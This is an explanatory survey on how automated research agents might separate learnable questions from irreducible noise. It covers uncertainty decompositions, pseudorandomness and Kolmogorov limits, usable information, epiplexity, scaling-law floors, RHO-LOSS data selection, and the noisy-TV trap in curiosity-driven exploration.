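# Can automated research agents tell learnable questions from irreducible noise?

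## What separates a learnable question from noise?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes experiments, runs them and uses the results to decide what to do next. Every experiment uses computing time or money, so the agent needs a rule for choosing which unpredictable outcomes to study. Some are unpredictable only because the agent has not learned enough, while others would stay unpredictable however long it studied them, and the two kinds can look identical in the data.

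Suppose an agent has enough computing for 100 training runs of a small neural network and faces three open questions: whether a new training method beats the old one, why the network fails on one group of inputs, and which random starting states, or "seeds", produce the best networks. The seed question will very probably never yield a usable pattern. Scores differ from seed to seed, and each batch of runs brings new surprises that don't help predict the next batch. An agent that pursues this question can use all 100 runs and learn nothing useful. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe the same error in agents that explore simulated worlds, which can fixate on television static and keep gathering observations that do not improve their model of the world.

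The opposite error is to abandon a learnable question. Suppose the first ten runs on the failing inputs show no pattern, and the agent attributes the failures to chance. It skips the remaining 90 runs and misses the finding. This mistake is probably harder to catch than chasing noise, because an agent that has stopped collecting data on a question will not see the evidence that it should have continued. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) warn in *Position* that human practitioners may also miss gains from a richer model or another source of data when they label an uncertainty irreducible.

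### The two kinds of uncertainty

Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty is uncertainty that more data or thought would remove. Irreducible noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is variation that stays unpredictable however much an agent learns from the inputs available to it.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that share the same possible answers: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on both. A dictionary would show that *kichwa* means head, but no reference work would help predict the coin toss.

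A learnable question, then, is one on which a given agent, with its data, tools and computing budget, can still reduce its uncertainty.

### Putting numbers on the split

Entropy, written H, measures how unpredictable an outcome is. An even chance between two outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 chance about 0.47 bit, and a certainty 0. Suppose an agent wants to predict an outcome y, and does not know the value θ (theta) of whatever governs y, such as the bias of a coin. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the agent's uncertainty like this:

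H[y] = I(y;θ) + E[H(y|θ)]

H[y] is the entropy of the agent's actual prediction, which averages over every value of θ the agent considers possible, weighted by probability. H(y|θ) is the entropy that would remain if the agent knew θ, and E averages it over the possible values with the same weights. So E[H(y|θ)], the expected conditional entropy, is the irreducible part. I(y;θ), the mutual information between y and θ, measures how much learning θ would sharpen the prediction of y on average. It is symmetric, so it also measures how much one observation of y would teach the agent about θ on average, which makes it useful for choosing experiments.

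Real models have too many possible values of θ to average over. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the usual estimate, which uses a handful of separately trained models. It equals the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average of their individual entropies.

Variance has a counterpart:

Var[y] = Var(E[y|θ]) + E[Var(y|θ)]

Here Var(E[y|θ]) is the reducible part, which measures how far the average outcome shifts as θ shifts. E[Var(y|θ)] is the average scatter that remains once θ is fixed. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that both formulas are cases of one general law, but they can still give different answers. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that variance does not capture the shape of a distribution. For example, two candidate processes might have the same average,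 with one producing outcomes in a single hump and the other in two humps on either side of that average. The reducible variance is then zero, since the average does not move. Mutual information is correctly above zero, because a few observations would tell the processes apart.

### Three coins

An agent must predict the next toss of each of three coins. It knows that the first coin is fair. It knows nothing about the second coin's bias, so it treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). It knows that the third coin always lands the same way, but not which way. In each case its best prediction is 50/50, so each toss carries 1 bit of uncertainty.

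For the fair coin, knowing θ leaves the full bit of entropy in place, so the reducible part is 0. For the one-way coin, θ is either 0 or 1, and knowing it would make the toss certain, so the whole bit is reducible. For the coin of unknown bias, averaging the entropy −θ log₂θ − (1−θ) log₂(1−θ) over all values of θ from 0 to 1 gives 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bit. This average is the noise, and the remaining 0.28 bit is reducible.

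| Coin | Total entropy | Reducible | Irreducible | Reducible share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unknown bias | 1 bit | 0.28 bit | 0.72 bit | one third |
| Always the same unknown way | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | all |

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, treat such figures as an objection to the formula. The one-way coin gets the higher score, even though an agent facing it has already ruled out all but two possibilities, while an agent facing the coin of unknown bias is as ignorant as it could be. They argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Kirchhof and colleagues find the field split on this case, with some definitions giving the one-way coin maximal reducible uncertainty and others almost none. The objection matters much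 less for choosing experiments, because the agent then wants to know how much a toss would teach it. One toss of the one-way coin shows which way it always lands, while one toss of the other coin leaves a wide range of biases possible.

A more serious limitation is that the 0.28 bit is an average over the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the coin of unknown bias is in fact fair. After thousands of tosses the agent will have learned a good deal about θ, but it will still predict the next toss at 50/50, so its uncertainty about that toss won't have fallen. If the coin instead favoured heads nine times in ten, the agent's uncertainty about the next toss would fall by about 0.53 bit. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes the general point that mutual information only estimates how much predictive uncertainty will eventually go away, and that the estimate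 can be far off when there is little data.

Wimmer and colleagues observed something similar when they trained classifiers on increasing shares of the training data, from 1% to 100%. The noise in the data stayed the same, but in three cases out of four the estimate of irreducible uncertainty started high and then fell. The early estimates had included some uncertainty that more training data could remove. The same error would lead an agent to drop a learnable question.

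Separating learnable uncertainty from noise can help even when the separation is imperfect. Depeweg and colleagues had a model pick its own training data on three small test problems, once by mutual information and once by total entropy. Choosing by mutual information led to clearly better predictions on two of the problems and about the same on the third.

### Noise for whom?

The coin calculation held fixed what the agent could observe and which processes it considered possible. Changing either one changes what counts as noise. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, built this dependence into their definitions. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not.

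A new measurement can make part of what looked like noise predictable. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023) reports on 350,757 coin flips. Heads came up half the time, but the coins landed on the side they had started on about 50.8% of the time. An observer who notes which side faces up before the toss can therefore predict slightly better than chance, gaining roughly 0.0002 bit per toss. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could do much better. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that an extra input typically raises the reducible uncertainty as it lowers the noise, because the larger model needs more data to fit.

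A better model can also reduce error. If an agent fits a straight line to points that lie on a curve, the line will miss however many points the agent collects. That error is irreducible as long as the agent considers only straight lines, but fitting a quadratic can remove it. This is called misspecification, which means that none of the possibilities a model allows for matches the real process.

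More computing can also make apparent noise predictable. The output of a pseudorandom number generator looks like coin flips until an observer has both the program and its starting number, and someone who has only the program may need an enormous search to find that number. A model with limited size and training time levels off at some error above the true noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) deliberately counts this excess error as noise too, to direct effort to what that particular model can still learn.

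For an agent that designs its own experiments, the choice of experiment probably matters most. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a simple example. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with even odds. Experiments at one setting return coin flips unrelated to the bit, and experiments at another setting return the bit itself. An agent that wants to predict the result at the informative setting, but experiments only at the other, has 1 bit of uncertainty. The formula classes all of it as reducible. More experiments at the uninformative setting never reduce it, but a single experiment at the informative setting removes it. Young concludes that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty and the way of acquiring data. A flat learning curve may therefore mean that the results are noise or that the agent is running the wrong experiment.

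### Where noise enters an experiment

Noise can come from the thing being studied or from how it is measured. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the combination as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". For agents built on language models, measurement includes the software tools they call. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that noisy tools add uncertainty that introspection on the model cannot estimate.

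Whether a source of noise is part of the thing under study or an error of measurement depends on the question. Seed noise, for example, is the variation between repeated training runs that comes from the random starting state rather than the change under test. An agent that wants to predict the score of the next run can't remove seed noise by repeating the experiment, because the noise is part of what it is trying to predict. But if the agent wants to know which of two methods is better on average, seed noise is measurement error, and repetition averages it out.

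Suppose the new training method raises the average score by 0.5 points, and single runs scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the agent compares one run of each method, the worse method comes out ahead about 36% of the time, assuming the scatter follows a bell curve. If it uses its whole budget of 100 runs, 50 for each method, that falls to about 0.6%. A true advantage of 0.05 points would take 10,000 runs to detect as reliably, which is 100 times the agent's budget.

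"Noise floor" can mean either the lowest prediction error reachable on a task or the smallest difference a measurement can resolve. More repetitions let a measurement resolve smaller differences, but they don't reduce the lowest reachable prediction error.

### Learnable and worth learning

An agent can also waste its budget on questions it can answer. Suppose two equally likely explanations remain for why the new training method works, and one experiment would decide between them. The agent then has one bit of reducible uncertainty. But if it only has to pick a method, and both explanations imply that the new one is better, the answer won't affect its choice. If it has to design the next method, the same experiment might be worth the whole budget.

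Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore start from the decision and define uncertainty as the loss an agent expects even when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. This is variance if the loss is squared error, and entropy if the loss is the logarithmic penalty for probability forecasts, so the choice between the two formulas above depends on what the prediction is for. Young similarly adds a correction to mutual information. An observation reduces the reducible uncertainty about a target by the amount it reveals about the hidden cause, minus what it would still reveal about that cause to someone who already knew the target. An observation can therefore reveal a lot about the cause without reducing the reducible uncertainty about the target at all.

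### Rules for choosing what to study

Researchers have proposed several rules that an agent can apply without knowing in advance which questions are learnable. Many of these rules use an intrinsic reward, a reward that the agent computes itself rather than one set by the task.

- Prediction error sends the agent where its predictions have been most wrong, and its best-known weakness is the noisy TV, a standard test in which a source of pure randomness competes for a curious agent's attention.
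- Learning progress sends it where its prediction error is falling fastest.
- Ensemble disagreement sends it where several models trained on the same problem differ most in their predictions.
- Bayesian surprise rewards results according to the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after it sees them.
- Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment is predicted to bring, computed before it is run, and Bayesian optimal design picks the experiment for which this is highest.

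Before the first toss, prediction error cannot rank the three coins, because a 50/50 forecast does equally badly on all of them. Their expected information gains about θ are different, at 0, 0.28 and 1 bits.

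## Can any test show that a question has no answer to be found?

No general test lets an agent identify and discard questions that contain only noise, which makes all of these rules harder to apply. An agent can prove that its results contain a pattern by predicting new ones better than chance, but failing to find a pattern proves much less, for reasons that come from both cryptography and the theory of computation. The tests that do work address a narrower question.

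### Noise from a short program

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard definition, which requires that for a seed of k bits, no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in k can tell the output from true coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as k grows. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator meets this definition exactly when no such algorithm can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance.

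Suppose an agent records a million bits from a generator with a secret 128-bit seed. All the uncertainty comes from the seed, so the stream has only 128 bits of entropy. With unlimited computing power, the agent could try all 2^128 seeds, keep the one that reproduces the first few hundred bits, and predict the rest perfectly. At a billion billion seeds per second, the search would take about ten trillion years. Until then, the agent's best forecast for every bit is 50/50, the same as for a fair coin. Yet under the entropy formula, with the seed as θ, the uncertainty about each bit counts as fully reducible.

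Nobody has proved that such generators exist. Their existence depends on that of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but there is no proof. Candidate generators are still widely used. For example, the machine-learning library JAX makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

The agent that wants to know which seeds produce the best networks is asking a question with a definite answer for every seed, provided the hardware computes reproducibly. The seed then fixes the score, and the agent can find it by running the training. A rule that picked out good seeds from their numbers alone would have to undo a cipher designed to give unrelated outputs for neighbouring keys.

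### Why unlimited computing would not help

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a string of a million coin flips almost certainly doesn't, because there are few short programs. At most one string in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. So it is natural to call data patternless when K(x) is about as large as the data.

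No program can compute K. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds, say, a billion bits. Writing "a billion" takes only a few characters, so the second program can be far shorter than a billion bits. It would then print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print, so the first program cannot exist.

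The mathematician Gregory Chaitin extended the argument to proofs in 1974. For any fixed system of axioms, there is a length L such that the system never proves K(x) > L for any particular string x, even though K(x) exceeds L for nearly all strings. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, which is less than most experiment logs contain. An agent that compresses its data has therefore proved that the data contain a pattern, but failing to compress them proves nothing about K.

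### Usable information

Both limits come from asking about every possible program. An agent uses only some of them, and the question becomes answerable once the agent specifies which ones.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of models that an observer is able to use. They write H_V(Y|X) for the lowest average logarithmic loss that any model in V reaches when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) for the lowest loss without X. The usable information is the difference:

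I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The set V must include models that ignore X, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a training run fails whenever exactly one of two settings is on, and each setting is on half the time, independently of the other. The settings determine the failure completely, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But a logistic regression, which only adds up a weight for each setting, can do no better than predicting a 50% chance of failure every time, so the usable information for that class of model is 0. If the agent also gives the regression the product of the two settings as an input, the usable information rises to the full bit, even though the process that causes the failures hasn't changed.

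Computation can therefore create usable information, which ordinary information theory rules out. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages. Encrypted text has high mutual information with the sender's plans but almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Decryption increases the usable information without adding anything from outside.

An agent can measure usable information, which is its main practical advantage over Kolmogorov complexity. For linear models with errors of a fixed spread, usable information reduces to the share of variance explained. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from N samples typically shrinks like 1/√N, as long as the models' log-probabilities are bounded and the set V is not too rich. A richer set can capture more patterns, but estimating usable information with it takes more data. *Mecha-nudges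 for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single examples, which can be negative when a model would have predicted that example better by ignoring the input.

### Epiplexity

Usable information measures how much an input improves a prediction. It doesn't measure how much a model had to learn to make that prediction, which is the quantity Finzi and colleagues set out to capture. They consider all programs that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data X, and pick the program P* that minimises

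|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. For P*, they call the first term the *epiplexity* of the data and the second its *time-bounded entropy*. Roughly, epiplexity measures the structure an observer with that much computing power can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

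Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every string is equally likely") predicts them as well as any program can. An alternating string of zeros and ones has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output, like coin flips, has high entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to polynomial time.

Their most useful small example uses cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its starting state, under three different rules. All three rules are deterministic, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about the result.

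| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

An agent watching the loss under rule 30 would conclude that the outcomes were noise. In another experiment, which ran the same rule for 8 steps, the model learned to predict the outcome as well as theoretically possible, but fell short of the optimum when predicting the start from the outcome. So the same rule can look learnable or random depending on the number of steps and the direction of the prediction.

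In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for 4 steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the model, which makes the lowest achievable loss h bits. With enough computing, the models reached this loss. The computing they needed grew exponentially with h, which fits a strategy of trying all 2^h possibilities for the hidden cells and ruling out those that disagree with the cells seen so far.

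The usual estimate of epiplexity is a heuristic, the area between the loss curve and its final value. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens, the area is half a million bits. If the loss never falls, the area is zero. A more rigorous method trains a second model on data that the first one generates. It typically takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

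A research agent would get the estimate only after running the training that the estimate was supposed to help it choose. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives a low-compute signal for each batch of data. An agent could still run small pilots and compare them. As Finzi and colleagues stress, a high score does not mean that the structure is relevant to the agent's question.

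### Repeating the experiment exactly

The strongest negative result available to an agent is an upper limit on how much its inputs can explain, which it can find by rerunning experiments with every controlled input unchanged. Suppose scores have a total variance of 1.0 across all the settings the agent tries, and repeats at the same settings have an average variance of 0.7. The variance formula, with the controlled inputs in place of θ, gives 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 as the variance in the average score due to those inputs. No model that receives only those inputs can explain more than 30% of the total variance, whatever its class and however much computing it uses.

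However, this ceiling applies only to the inputs the agent recorded. The 0.7 includes the effects of anything unrecorded that changes between repeats, as well as true chance. Suppose 0.5 of the 0.7 comes from the order of the network's training data. Once the agent records the order and treats it as an input, the ceiling rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Medical studies face the same problem. *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (Kong and Valiant, 2018) mentions the question of how much disease risk is associated with genes. When researchers study that question, any environmental causes they don't measure are counted together with chance.

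The ceiling can also be far too high. If each setting has its own machine for all its repeats, the effect of the machine looks like an effect of the setting. And if the agent treats the random seed as a controlled input, repeats on reproducible hardware agree exactly, so the variance among them is 0 and the ceiling is 100%, even though finding a pattern across seeds is still hopeless. A low ceiling is therefore informative, but a high one doesn't show that there is an answer to find.

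A small sample also makes the estimate imprecise. If the agent spends its 100 runs on 50 pairs of repeats, and the scatter follows a bell curve, the estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.14. The true ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.6, even if the agent knows the total variance exactly. The bound also covers only effects on the average score. An input that makes scores more erratic without changing their average explains none of the variance, but it might still be useful to find.

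### Measuring learnability before learning

Repeats are not always possible, and they give only an upper limit. Kong and Valiant directly estimate how much of an outcome a linear model could explain, even when there are too few samples to learn that model.

With d inputs, learning even a weakly accurate linear model takes a number of samples proportional to d, but estimating how well the best linear model would do takes a number proportional to √d. The method multiplies the two outcomes in each pair of samples, then multiplies the result by the inner product of their inputs, which is large when the inputs are alike. If the outcome depends on the inputs, samples with similar inputs tend to have similar outcomes, so the products are positive on average. If the outcome is noise, the products average out to about zero. The average over all pairs estimates the variance that the best linear model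 would explain. A thousand samples contain almost 500,000 pairs, which is enough to estimate this variance accurately even with many thousands of inputs, though not to identify which inputs matter.

With d inputs and n samples, the error is about √(d+n)/n, multiplied by a constant. Ignoring that constant, for 10,000 inputs the error is about 1 with 100 samples, which is as large as the whole variance, and about 0.1 with 1,000 samples. A small multiple of √d samples is therefore not enough for a precise answer. With fewer than some multiple of √d samples, no method can reliably tell an outcome that is almost free of noise from one that is pure noise.

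These figures assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance (or that the agent knows their correlations and can correct for them), and that extreme values are not too common. The outcome can depend on the inputs in any way, but the estimate measures only the linear part of that relationship, so it would be zero in the example of the two settings. The method extends to curves if the agent adds squares and products of the inputs as further inputs.

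If the agent doesn't know the correlations, it needs more samples. The number needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to d^(1−√ε), where d is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and an error of 0.01, d^(1−√ε) is about 4,000, which must still be multiplied by a factor that depends on ε and can be large. Kong and Valiant prove that if the agent also can't assume limits on the correlations and on the size of the effects, there is a number of samples proportional to d at which no method can reliably separate a perfectly linear outcome from pure noise. This is because the whole signal might lie in some combination of inputs that hardly varies in the data.

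The method did better in trials than the theory guarantees. One dataset held scores and tasting notes for 150,000 wines. A linear model could explain about 30% of the variance in the scores when each note was represented by its first 20 words, and about 53% when it was represented by pairs of words. In both cases, the method gave promising estimates from fewer samples than the model had inputs. An agent with only the simpler representation might have attributed the remaining 70% of the variance to the whims of wine critics, even though the text could explain a good part of it.

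They also tried a version for yes-or-no outcomes on images of handwritten digits, separating 0–4 from 5–9. This version assumes balanced classes and inputs that follow a bell curve. Pixel values don't follow one, but the method still gave a reasonable estimate of the best linear classifier's error from fewer than 400 images of 784 pixels each. An ordinary logistic regression fitted 1,500 images perfectly but failed to generalise.

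This could help a research agent decide what to measure next. Kong and Valiant suggest collecting a modest amount of two kinds of data, such as genetic and epigenetic, and estimating which would support the better predictor before paying for more of either.

### Extrapolating the learning curve

Another approach is to measure how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow, and to work out where it is heading. Scaling laws for language models do this with the formula

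L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. As N and D grow, the last two terms vanish and E remains. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the best-known law of this form, "Chinchilla", in 2022. They identified E with the entropy of natural text, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) recounts.

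Even in theory, E depends on the inputs. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a law in which the floor is the lowest loss any model could reach from the inputs it gets. It divides this floor into a part that more context would remove and a "subjective" part that would remain. Adding parameters or training data reduces neither part.

The fitted value of E may not be close to that floor anyway, because very different constants can match the same data. For example, if x is model size, the curve 1.5 + 2x^−0.2 levels off at 1.5 and the curve 1 + 2.5x^−0.152 levels off at 1, but between x = 1 and x = 10 they never differ by more than about 0.01. That difference could easily be less than the scatter between training runs.

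Real scaling laws have this problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training results in roughly the usual way, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. Far beyond the tested range, the alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. These factors compare whole curves, so they don't isolate the uncertainty in E, though E was one of the parameters free to vary. A change in E can also be offset by a change in the exponents. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving E out changed the fitted exponent almost twofold for six language models.

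The choice of formula matters at least as much. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same results on programming code. The Chinchilla form gave a substantial floor, which implies that much of the loss is noise, while a more flexible form called Farseer gave a floor near zero, which implies that almost none of it is. The paper argues that the floor near zero may be more accurate, because a long enough stretch of preceding text is unique and so has only one continuation.

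Poor tuning can also hide a learnable pattern. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. An agent that tried 16 and saw no trend would have blamed noise when the cause was too little tuning. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with thorough tuning, extrapolating the loss from small models compounds small errors.

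Reported error bars don't necessarily help. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data behind one of Hoffmann and colleagues' fits and found that the published formula matched the data badly. The formula's confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the constant more carefully. It uses an extrapolated floor of 0.593 bits per byte, while the best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. Since no one has observed a loss between these values, the paper varies its assumed floor from one to the other. This seems worth copying, because any floor below the best observed loss is a guess.

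Any such extrapolation also assumes that the learner will keep improving in the same way. In one experiment by Finzi and colleagues, models that predicted a rule-54 automaton directly did better at small compute budgets than models that wrote out the intermediate steps. With enough compute, the step-by-step models suddenly gave a much shorter description of the data, probably because they had learned to run the rule itself. Extending a smooth curve through the earlier results would not have predicted this improvement.

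### Subtracting a reference model's loss

All of these tests assess a whole question or dataset. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) introduced a score for single training examples, the reducible holdout loss (RHO-LOSS), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*. They first trained a small reference model on separate holdout data. They then scored each candidate example by its loss under the model being trained minus its loss under the reference model, and trained on the highest-scoring examples.

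Suppose a model in training has a loss of 4.0 on a mislabelled photo, 2.0 on an unfamiliar but correctly labelled one, and 0.1 on one it has already learned. Choosing the photo with the highest loss would select the mislabelled one. If the reference model's losses are 3.8, 0.5 and 0.1, subtracting them gives scores of 0.2, 1.5 and 0, so the unfamiliar but correctly labelled photo now ranks highest.

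When Mindermann and colleagues gave 10% of the training examples random labels, selection by loss picked far more of the corrupted examples than random choice, and RHO-LOSS mostly avoided them. On small photographs in ten classes with that noise added, final accuracy was 28% for selection by loss, 85% for random choice and 91% for RHO-LOSS. On a million clothing photos from the web, RHO-LOSS trained in 18 times fewer steps on average across several kinds of network.

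Counting only training steps overstates the saving, though, because the method scores ten candidates for every one it trains on. By the paper's estimate, that scoring takes over three times as much computation as the training itself. Measured in total computation, the saving on the clothing photos was 2.7-fold. When *No Train No Gain* (2023) tested the method on language models, its main comparison therefore counted the scoring as part of the training budget. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) adapted the idea to pretraining, using a small stand-in model. In a fine-tuning test in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025), RHO-LOSS still did slightly better than a variant that needs less computation and trains no reference model.

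The weak point is that reference loss is high for rare examples and those too hard for the reference model, as well as for mislabelled ones. In the clothing experiment, the reference model was only 62% accurate. That was enough to speed up training, where skipping some useful examples does little harm because there are plenty more. A research agent that used the same subtraction to choose questions would tend to drop those its reference model could not answer, and some of these might be the most valuable on its list.

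### What a failed search establishes

All of these tests except exact repeats depend on a class of model. From a negative result, an agent can conclude at most that the question is not learnable by that class of model with the computing budget it used and the inputs it recorded. A negative result from exact repeats doesn't depend on the class of model or the computing budget, but it still depends on the recorded inputs.

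Even the limited claim requires some evidence that the search would have found a pattern if one existed. An agent can test this by adding an artificial effect of known size to a copy of its results and running the same analysis. If the analysis misses an artificial effect that accounts for 10% of the variance, finding nothing in the real data doesn't rule out a real effect of that size. In the example of the network that fails on one group of inputs, an analysis of ten runs would probably detect only the largest effects.

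A new measurement, a better model or more computing power can still overturn such a result. With 20 hidden cells in the rule 30 experiment, an agent that tried every possibility would need about a million attempts per example. An agent limited to about a thousand could truthfully report that it had found the outcomes unlearnable, and one with a thousand times as much computing power could truthfully report the opposite.

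## Why does curiosity driven by prediction error get stuck on noise?

With no general test for noise, an agent still needs some way to decide what to study next, and the oldest rule is to go where its forecasts have been most wrong. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991 for agents that learn by reinforcement, which means that they adjust their behaviour to collect more reward. The agent trains a model to forecast its next observation, and its intrinsic reward is the error of that forecast:

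r = ‖x′ − x̂′‖²

Here x′ is what the agent observes after acting, x̂′ is its forecast, and the reward r is the squared distance between them. In unfamiliar places the forecasts are poor and the reward is high, so the agent explores even if nobody has designed a reward for exploring.

When the observations are images, much of the error can come from irrelevant details, such as leaves moving in the wind. To avoid this, Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017) had the agent predict a compact summary of the next image, called its features. They got these features by training a network to infer, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken in between. The network needs only the parts of the scene that the agent's actions affect, so its features should leave out the leaves. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared these features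 with several alternatives. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment tested, but features from a network with random, untrained weights did surprisingly well.

### Why the reward for noise never fades

Suppose an agent can press a button that always turns on a lamp, or flip a fair coin. It records each outcome as 0 or 1, starts with a forecast of 0.5 for both actions, and after each try moves the forecast for that action a fifth of the way towards the outcome.

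The first press of the button gives a reward of 0.5², or 0.25. The second gives 0.16, the third 0.10 and the tenth less than 0.005. Even if the agent pressed the button forever, its total reward would be only about 0.69. The first flip of the coin also gives 0.25, but no forecast can bring the average below that, so three flips give more on average than the button ever could. In the long run the coin gives about 0.28 per flip, slightly above the minimum, because the forecast keeps drifting towards recent results.

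In general, the expected reward for an outcome y with forecast ŷ is

E[(y − ŷ)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − ŷ)²

Learning reduces only the second term. If the reward uses a logarithmic penalty instead of squared error, it settles at the entropy of the outcome. Burda and colleagues point out that an agent with a perfect model would then seek out the most random events available.

The second term isn't all useful either. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2021) divides it into variance, which more data would reduce, and bias, which comes from the limits of the model. A curious agent should look for high variance, but it observes only the total error. An outcome that is too complicated for its model can therefore hold its attention just as a coin flip does.

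The research agent with 100 training runs would have the same problem. Suppose again that single runs scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1 point and that the new training method adds 0.5 points. If the agent expects no improvement, its expected reward for the first run of the new method is 1.25, of which 1 comes from noise and 0.25 from the improvement. Running the old method with another seed teaches the agent nothing useful, but the expected reward is still 1, and it stays at 1 for every repeat until the budget is gone.

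### The agent with the remote control

Burda and colleagues rewarded agents for prediction error in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. In most of these tests, the agents received no game score and no signal that a game had ended. With Pathak's features, they still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with random features reached 11 different levels.

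None of these games showed the effect of noise clearly, so the team built a test for it. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Agents with curiosity typically learned to reach the goal every time, while those without it never found the goal. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel.

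The television slowed learning drastically, both with random features and with Pathak's. Pathak's features were meant to leave out anything the agent could not affect, but the agent could change the channel on this television. A change of channel reveals which action the agent has just taken, so a network trained to infer the action is likely to keep the screen in its features.

When the experiment ran long enough, some agents escaped the trap and learned to reach the goal consistently, probably because reaching it gave them a separate reward.

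Noise can also trap an agent when there is no television in its environment. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained a prediction-error agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. They used "sticky actions", a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Actions were equally likely to repeat everywhere in the game, but a repeat made the most difference at the boundary between the rooms, where the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it across and the two possible views were completely different. It scored 400 points on average, while the same learning algorithm without any curiosity scored 2,497.

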